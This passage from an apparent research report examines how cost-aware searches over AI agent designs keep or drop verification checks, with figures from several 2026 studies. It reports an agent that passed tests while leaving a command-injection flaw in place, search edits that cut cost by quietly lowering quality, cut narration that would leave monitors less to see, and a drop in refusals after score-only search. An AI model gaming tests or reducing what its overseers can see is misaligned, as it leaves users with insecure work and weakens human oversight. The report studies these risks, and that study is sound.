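If *v* is zero, the left side can't be positive, so the check only adds a penalty in the search, however useful it is to users.

Security flaws are a common example, because insecure code can pass all its tests. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent designs on 150 security-related programming tasks. Among 1,030 usable results, they confirmed 170 programs that passed the available functional checks but were insecure. One agent had to repair code that let outsiders run commands on the computer. It limited the input length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

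A search that scored these designs on passing tests would have counted all 170 as successes. Some designs included a reviewer, another call to the model that inspects the code, but the reviewers rarely flagged the flaws. Better reviewers wouldn't have raised the test score, and would have lowered it if a security repair had broken something the tests covered. Bai and colleagues chose tasks to find a range of failures, and all the designs used GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, so the results don't show how common such flaws are in current agents.

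Scorers can also reject correct work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark that Zou and colleagues used. Of 138 tasks that a leading model didn't solve consistently, 59.4 percent had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. If a task's test is faulty, a check that leads the agent to the right answer may lower the agent's score.

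### Rare errors

A check can't improve the score on a batch that doesn't contain the error it targets, and an error that occurs on 1 percent of tasks is absent from about 82 percent of 20-task batches. If the check detects 60 percent of such errors and the agent repairs half of those, together they fix 0.3 percent of tasks, and about 94 percent of batches (0.997²⁰) contain no repaired task. A search that compares designs one batch at a time would therefore usually measure the check's added tokens and latency but no gain in score.

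A search would need about 1,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of at least one repair. At β = 1, a gain of 0.3 points justifies spending at most 0.3 cents per task, however many tasks the search runs.

False alarms are also a bigger problem when errors are rare. If the check flags a tenth of correct answers, about 94 percent of its alarms are false. The check then does more harm than good if the agent makes more than about 3 percent of those wrongly flagged answers wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) found a similar problem with tools that check citations. Verification by a language model cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools and was worthwhile only where bad citations were common or people reviewed the alarms.

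Some rare errors are worth preventing because they do a lot of damage. Suppose an error deletes a customer's files and costs $50. A check that fixes it on 0.3 percent of tasks saves 15 cents per task and costs 4 cents. If the score counts the deletion as one wrong answer worth a dollar, the check's measured benefit is only 0.3 cents per task, and the search drops it. A developer could give such failures more weight in the score or include more tasks in which they occur. If the error occurred on 20 percent of the sample tasks, the same check would fix 6 percent of the sample, a measured benefit of 6 cents per task, and the search could keep it despite the 4-cent cost.

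### The same check dropped and kept

The coding agent's test run shows how these factors combine. We again assume that the agent gets 26 percent of tasks wrong without tests, and that tests flag 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of correct ones. The agent would then repair half of the flagged wrong answers and spoil a quarter of the flagged correct ones. Running the tests costs 4 cents per task and β is 1, so a correct answer is worth a dollar.

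The search keeps the test run only if the scorer counts at least 75 percent of the errors that the agent repairs. If the scorer counts only half of them, the search drops the test run, even though the repairs are worth as much to users as when every error is counted.

Now suppose the design uses a very cheap rule to pick out the riskier half of the tasks, which contains 80 percent of the errors, and runs the tests only on that half. The average cost falls to 2 cents per task, and the agent has fewer chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

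| Per 100 tasks | Tests on every task, all errors counted | Tests on every task, half counted | Tests on the riskier half, half counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that the scorer counts | 7.80 | 3.90 | 3.12 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Cost, in correct answers | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Net effect on the search's score | +1.95 | −1.95 | +0.39 |
| Decision | Keep | Drop | Keep |

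The selective test run scores high enough for the search to keep it, even though the scorer misses half of the repaired errors. It is also better for users, because when all repairs are counted, it is worth about 3.5 cents per task after costs, compared with about 2 cents for testing every answer. But its lead in the search's score is only 0.39 points per 100 tasks, so random variation in a small batch could easily cause the search to drop it.

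## What cost-aware searches kept and what they dropped

In the earlier examples, a search either keeps or deletes the coding agent's one check. Some designs from real searches instead run a check only when there is a sign of trouble, some combine it with another step, and some move it into ordinary code that uses no tokens.

### The same task at different prices

Borthwick submitted nine RoboPhD agents for DS-1000, whose problems come from Stack Overflow questions about seven Python libraries. Hidden tests grade each answer. Agents can run code for free in an isolated Python environment, so only model calls count toward cost. Four of the nine show how the checks change with price.

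| Cost per problem | Accuracy | Answers per problem | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents | 73.7% | One | Format repair only |
| 3.7 cents | 85.3% | Three | Runs all three, compares the results and adjudicates disagreements |
| 5.4 cents | 87.3% | Three, or five after a three-way split | Runs them all, takes a majority vote and calls a judge if the vote fails |
| 12.7 cents | 86.2% | Four | Runs them all and also asks a strong model for criticism every time |

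The cheapest agent makes a single call to GPT-5.4 with a 59-word instruction. In earlier rounds, the meta-agent built agents that ran the answer and retried after a crash, compared several executed answers, or switched to longer reasoning. It rejected all three after seeing their results. According to its notes, wrong answers to these problems run without crashing, so a crash test doesn't catch them. An extra call to vote or verify also tended to replace simple correct answers with overcomplicated wrong ones, so a check like that fails the keep-or-drop condition even if it is free.

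Running code is more useful when there are several answers to compare, because a disagreement can reveal an error that causes no crash. The 3.7-cent agent gets answers from three companies' models and compares the results, including each column's data type, which the hidden tests also check. If the results agree, it submits the answer. If they don't, it makes one call with high reasoning effort to choose between them, then verifies the chosen answer and repairs it if necessary. The comparison uses no tokens, so most of the added cost comes from the extra answers and the call that chooses between them.

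The two agents tie at

(0.853 − 0.737) / (0.037 − 0.002) = 0.116 / 0.035 ≈ 3.3 correct answers per dollar.

The checks and extra answers are worth the cost if a correct answer is worth more than about 30 cents. Switching from the 3.7-cent agent to the 5.4-cent one costs about 85 cents per additional correct answer.

RoboPhD's penalty in the low-price run was far above the break-even rate. The target was 0.3 cents per problem, and each 0.03 cents of average overspending counted as one wrong answer in a batch of 20, or about 167 correct answers per dollar. The 3.7-cent agent would have lost the equivalent of 113 answers on 20 problems, so this run could not have selected it.

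Claude Opus 4.8 was the meta-agent for both the 0.2-cent and the 3.7-cent agent, so the two are fairly comparable. However, results vary a lot between single runs. Two other runs, which had the same 5-cent target and differed only in an optional refinement procedure, ended with 83.0 percent accuracy at 1.7 cents and 75.1 percent at 0.7 cents. Some of the difference between the 0.2-cent and 3.7-cent agents may therefore come from luck in the search.

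### Checks added as the budget allowed

The 3.7-cent agent came from a run with an 8-cent target. Early in that run, the meta-agent wrote that accuracy was "the only lever" and listed "multi-sample verification" as one way to spend its unused budget. Borthwick later tested the leading agents from several stages on 900 held-out problems. The last column below shows the added cost divided by the added accuracy at each stage.

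| Stage | Main addition | Accuracy | Cost per problem | Cost of each additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | One call to a small model | 69.4% | 0.05 cents | |
| Round 2 | Runs the answer and calls a stronger model if it fails | 76.3% | 0.16 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Round 6 | Compares results from different models and uses a judge | 82.4% | 1.32 cents | 19 cents |
| Round 11 | Better judging | 83.2% | 2.36 cents | $1.33 |
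| Final agent | A third company's model and more detailed comparisons | 84.4% | 2.95 cents | 48 cents |

These are Borthwick's internal measurements, so the final row differs from the official result of 85.3 percent at 3.7 cents. The last two gains are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

Each addition addressed errors that the previous checks had missed. After round 2, many remaining errors came from code that ran cleanly but gave a subtly wrong answer, so the meta-agent added the comparison between models. None of the additions incurred a penalty, because every agent stayed below 8 cents. Under a weighted sum that valued a correct answer at a dollar, the better judging in round 11 alone would have lowered the score. Together with the final stage, it would have raised the score slightly, because the two cost about 82 cents per additional correct answer.

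The round 2 result also casts doubt on dropping the checks in the low-price run. In the 8-cent run, an agent that ran its answer and called a stronger model after a failure scored 76.3 percent at 0.16 cents. Borthwick's internal meter gave 70 to 89 percent of the official cost for agents with several models, so the official figure would probably be about 0.2 cents. That is below the low-price run's target and about the same price as the agent selected in that run, which scored 73.7 percent. The scores come from separate evaluations and are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but a useful check evidently fit within the target. The 6.9-point gain over the starting agent is only 1.4 answers in a batch of 20, so a search could easily miss it.

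RoboPhD's agents for finding scientific papers also rechecked more as their budgets grew. The cheapest, at 0.6 cents per query, uses a small model to rate up to 90 papers once. The 5.3-cent agent uses the small model to grade candidates in bulk and a stronger model to regrade the best ones. The 23.2-cent agent infers several relevance criteria, uses the small model to rate each candidate against all of them, and then uses the stronger model to judge the top candidates. Scores rose from 22.0 to 37.5 and then 50.1 out of 100, though the agents also differed in how they searched for papers.

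Access to a cheap model let agents check more candidate papers. Borthwick repeated the run that produced the 23.2-cent agent, but made only one model available. The agent limited to the small model graded up to 930 papers per query but had no stronger model for the second look. The agent limited to the stronger model graded at most 212. They scored 49.3 and 45.9, respectively, compared with 51.0 for the original agent on the same measure. Only the stronger-model agent's drop is clearly larger than chance, at about four standard errors.

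### Fewer repeated checks and one final check

Pan and colleagues evolved Harness Pro's lite, medium and heavy designs from two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The table gives results for Codex with GPT-5.5. Terminal-Bench 2 covers command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro covers software repair, and ProgramBench covers program reconstruction. The percentages are the share of tasks solved, except on ProgramBench, where they are the average share of tests passed.

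| Design | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-Bench Pro | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Codex | 69.5%, $0.89 | 59.0%, $1.88 | 60.3%, $2.65 |
| Lite | 72.9%, $0.43 | 72.3%, $0.80 | 64.3%, $2.18 |
| Medium | 76.3%, $0.56 | 79.0%, $1.26 | 67.9%, $2.90 |
| Heavy | 80.8%, $0.72 | 80.7%, $1.97 | 69.6%, $2.95 |

The lite design had higher quality and lower cost than the original on all three benchmarks. Moving from the medium design to the heavy one costs about $3.60 per additional task solved on Terminal-Bench 2 and about $42 on SWE-Bench Pro.

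Some of the savings came from cutting repeated checks. In one training task, an agent successfully set up a mailing list in all three attempts. According to the search's analysis, the agent's own test of joining, posting to and leaving the list produced useful information. But the agent also reran a supplied evaluation script that had already passed, and each rerun created user accounts, sent mail through the queues and waited for retries. In one attempt, the agent's own test temporarily broke mail delivery, and the agent had to track down the cause.

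The evolved designs for Terminal-Bench 2 discourage this kind of repetition. A separate model call first reads the task and assigns it one of five profiles, each with a level of reasoning effort and a limit on tool calls. As the agent works, the harness reminds it to keep the checks the task requires but not to repeat checks when nothing has changed. It later tells the agent to stop exploring, fix any known failure, recheck the final result once and finish. The three designs apply these rules at different points, as the settings for ordinary tasks show.

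| Setting for ordinary tasks | Lite | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reminder against repeated checks | 14 tool calls | 14 tool calls | 18 tool calls |
| First reminder to finish | 26 tool calls | 26 tool calls | 38 tool calls |
| Further tool calls blocked after | 38 tool calls | 44 tool calls | 60 tool calls |
| Final check | Compare the result with every requirement | Same as lite | Compare the result with every requirement, using independent evidence |

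Lite and medium have the same verification instructions. Lite saves money by blocking tool calls earlier and by using medium instead of high reasoning effort on the most demanding tasks. Heavy adds instructions for stricter checks, such as testing numerical results against something other than the assumptions built into the agent's own code, or testing a service with several parts from outside and repeating operations.

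The final check is still only an instruction. An agent that uses up its tool calls too early can't run any more tests, and the harness prompts it to answer from the evidence it already has. This is more likely in lite, where the limit is six calls lower.

Pan and colleagues also gave their search explicit guidance to protect checks. In the cost-focused instruction, they asked for real efficiency gains and ruled out savings from "weakening validation." In the performance-focused instruction, they suggested independent verification as one possible improvement, and the heavy design ended up with it. So the final check's survival doesn't show that a search with only a numerical cost penalty would have kept it.

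The routing rules are less reassuring. They are meant to maximize expected success per dollar, and they give the smallest budget to tasks with no reliable way to check partial progress, such as long sessions in a graphical interface and work that depends on visual judgment. In the medium design, such a task gets low reasoning effort and at most 14 tool calls, while a complex problem with a precise local test gets high effort and up to 54. For users, this means the least effort goes to work whose errors may be hardest to notice, although it makes sense on a benchmark, where an expensive failure scores no better than a cheap one.

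Reducing effort on every task did much more damage. When Pan and colleagues set reasoning effort to low throughout RHO, an earlier search that optimizes only for quality, the share of tasks solved fell from 76.3 to 62.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 80.0 to 59.0 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. This saved 64 cents and $1.60 per task, respectively, or about $4.70 and $7.60 for each task no longer solved. A search that scores designs by a weighted sum of quality and cost would still favor low effort on Terminal-Bench 2 if its weights priced a solved task below $4.70. But such a large loss was avoidable, since Harness Pro's lite design solved 72.9 percent of the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks for slightly less money than low-effort RHO.

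### Merged and conditional checks

A search can also make a check use fewer tokens without running it less often. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to reduce the token use of Pi, an existing coding harness. Their research agent started with 152 ideas and tried them in 535 test environments. It kept four changes, two of which concern checks.

The first change, Action Fusion, lets the agent attach a follow-up command to a file edit and receive both results together. Previously, Pi often edited a file and then made a separate request to test, build or run the program. Combining the steps saves one model call and the context that call would have resent. The agent still makes two requests if it needs to see the edit before choosing a command. A prompt asking the agent to combine the steps proved unreliable, so the search built the option into the editing tool.

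The second change shortens long build and test logs. A cheaper model extracts the important lines into a summary, and ordinary code then checks that the quotations are exact and that the summary gives the right exit status, which indicates whether the command succeeded. If either check fails, the main model gets the original log. The verification step, which the search added, makes this cost-saving measure safer and uses no tokens.

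Liu and colleagues evaluated the changes on 51 tasks from EdgeBench, a benchmark for coding agents that work for long periods. The search had used only GPT-5.6 Sol, so the runs with Opus 5 test whether the changes carry over to another model. Costs are totals for all 51 tasks.

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 44.8 points, $1,339 | 44.8 points, $1,741 |
| Pi with merged edits and tests | 46.7 points, $1,235 | 50.5 points, $1,605 |
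| Pi with shortened logs | 44.6 points, $1,200 | 43.4 points, $1,456 |
| Pi with all four changes | 42.0 points, $894 | 42.2 points, $1,158 |

Merging tests with edits reduced cost and came with higher scores on both models. The full set of changes cut cost by a third but lowered the two models' scores by 2.8 and 2.5 points. It is unclear what caused the loss. Condensing the agent's accumulated context, one of the other two changes, lowered the score by 2.8 points on GPT-5.6 Sol when used alone but raised it by 4.4 on Opus 5. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

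The full set also solved fewer tasks than Pi on Terminal-Bench 4, 15 of 63 compared with 18, but it cost $211 in total compared with Pi's $286. It also cost less per solved task, $14.07 compared with $15.91. But it saved only about $25 for each additional task Pi solved, so a developer who values a solved task at more than that should prefer Pi, if the three-task difference is real.

RoboPhD's two most expensive DS-1000 agents show how running a check only when needed can save money. The 12.7-cent agent always gets four answers and a strong model's criticism. The later 5.4-cent agent starts with three answers and calls a judge only if the vote is inconclusive or a further test finds a problem. It runs that test when the agreeing answers use different code, writing a new input and rerunning them to see whether they still agree. The later agent scored 1.1 points higher at 43 percent of the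 cost, though a newer model had designed it.

Many of the checks kept in these lower-token designs, such as comparing outputs and confirming quotations, run mostly as ordinary code, so a token penalty favors them over asking a model to judge an answer. They are often more reliable too, but they can't replace a reviewer who notices that the program solves the wrong problem.

### When cost pressure helped and when it hurt

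Qian and colleagues found that ParetoSaddler produced better designs than a version of the search it builds on that considers only quality. This suggests that cost pressure did not mainly produce shortcuts. They compared the two on ClawMark, which contains office and professional tasks, and GAIA2, which simulates a changing environment with email, contacts and other services. Each test used kinds of tasks or simulated worlds that the search had not seen.

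| Design | ClawMark | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 70.9%, $1.17 | 56.2%, $0.78 |
| Search for quality only | 73.9%, $1.24 | 57.3%, $0.61 |
| ParetoSaddler, highest-quality design | 81.4%, $1.01 | 62.9%, $0.45 |

One reason is that a search can still reduce cost when quality is already perfect. In one GAIA2 round, the parent design solved all three sample tasks in all three attempts, so no edit could raise its score. The search found that the agent was reading whole emails and looking up contacts one at a time. An edit that filtered emails by date and looked up contacts in batches reduced the cost per task from 82 to 49 cents. On a wider set of tasks, it also raised quality from 54.4 to 55.9 percent. Another edit stopped the agent from waiting after it had finished. Neither edit lowered quality on the sample tasks.

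The search did worse when it could build only on edits that reduced cost. When Qian and colleagues tested this restriction, three candidates passed the first screening, compared with 11 under ParetoSaddler's usual rule. The restriction would have rejected an edit that raised quality by 4 points and cost by 10.5 percent. Under the usual rule, the search built on that edit and later found better designs.

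Some apparent savings were shortcuts. One edit on ClawMark reduced average cost by 7.2 percent and lowered quality by 5.6 points, a drop within the allowed limit. Nearly all the savings came from one research task on which quality fell sharply, while the other two tasks became more expensive. ParetoSaddler rejected the edit because too few of its resampled comparisons supported it, but a rule based on simple averages would have accepted it. On a wider set of tasks, the edited design was 2.8 points worse than its parent and 10.7 percent more expensive.

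A quality floor did not reliably prevent losses either. Qian and colleagues adapted Meta-Harness to minimize cost while keeping quality within 10 percentage points of the original, the same kind of objective that Jiang and colleagues set in HarnessMinusMinus. On GAIA2's test worlds, its design saved 16 cents per task but solved 39.8 percent of tasks, 16.4 points below the original. The floor applied only to tasks used during the search, so it couldn't guarantee quality on others. ParetoSaddler had the same floor and saved 34 cents per task while solving 56.1 percent, almost the same as the original. Even with the same cost objective, the outcome therefore depended heavily on how the search proposed and tested its edits.

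### Checks outside the evolved agent

The tests a search uses to compare designs also affect which designs it finds. When Pan and colleagues removed the component that writes Harness Pro's tests, the share of tasks solved by the final designs fell by 3.4 to 10 percentage points across two benchmarks and all three budgets.

| Design | Terminal-Bench 2, with and without generated tests | SWE-Bench Pro, with and without generated tests |
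|---|---|---|
| Lite | 72.9% and 67.8% | 72.3% and 64.0% |
| Medium | 76.3% and 72.9% | 79.0% and 69.0% |
| Heavy | 80.8% and 74.6% | 80.7% and 72.0% |

The benchmarks have only 59 and 100 test tasks, so the smallest drop is just two tasks, but performance dropped in all six cases. In four of the six, the designs found without generated tests were also more expensive. When weak tests miss wrong answers, a search has trouble separating useful work from waste, so it can produce designs that are both worse and more expensive.

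A developer can also put a check where the search can't remove it. The judge that scores RoboPhD's paper-finding agents never confirms that their quotations exist. Borthwick was concerned that the search might evolve agents that paraphrased more and more loosely, so from the start the evaluator discarded any passage that didn't match text the agent had retrieved. The evolved agent couldn't see or change this check, and its cost wasn't counted against the agent. Because the check was always there, the runs don't show whether agents would have begun to invent evidence without it.

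Liu and colleagues applied the same principle to the standards for accepting a change. They set the quality measures and the limits on acceptable losses before the search began, and the research agent could not change them. This prevents the agent from meeting the cost goal by lowering the standards, but it protects only the aspects of quality that the standards measure.

### Safety properties that the studies did not measure

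All four studies measured task performance and cost, and Pan and colleagues also measured time. None tested whether evolved agents became more likely to follow harmful requests, write insecure code or behave differently when they believed nobody was watching. Qian and colleagues state that they did not evaluate safety or harmlessness and that their gains are not evidence of either.

The studies also did not test whether a monitor could follow the evolved agents as well as the originals. Harness Pro's changes include a cost-saving reminder to suppress narration of the agent's process and general instructions to keep progress messages brief, which could both affect this. The narration is separate from the reasoning a model does before it acts, and cutting it need not affect the solution. But a person supervising the agent would have less to read, and neither the task score nor the cost penalty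 rewards preserving that information.

Safety losses can also occur without cost pressure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent after AFlow searched only for a higher score. If a cost-aware search produced a similar drop, the penalty might not be the cause. Testing this would require running the same search with and without the penalty and comparing refusal rates. A token penalty could even favor refusals, because they are usually much shorter than completed tasks. But if the sample tasks include no requests that an agent should refuse, neither search directly rewards preserving refusals.
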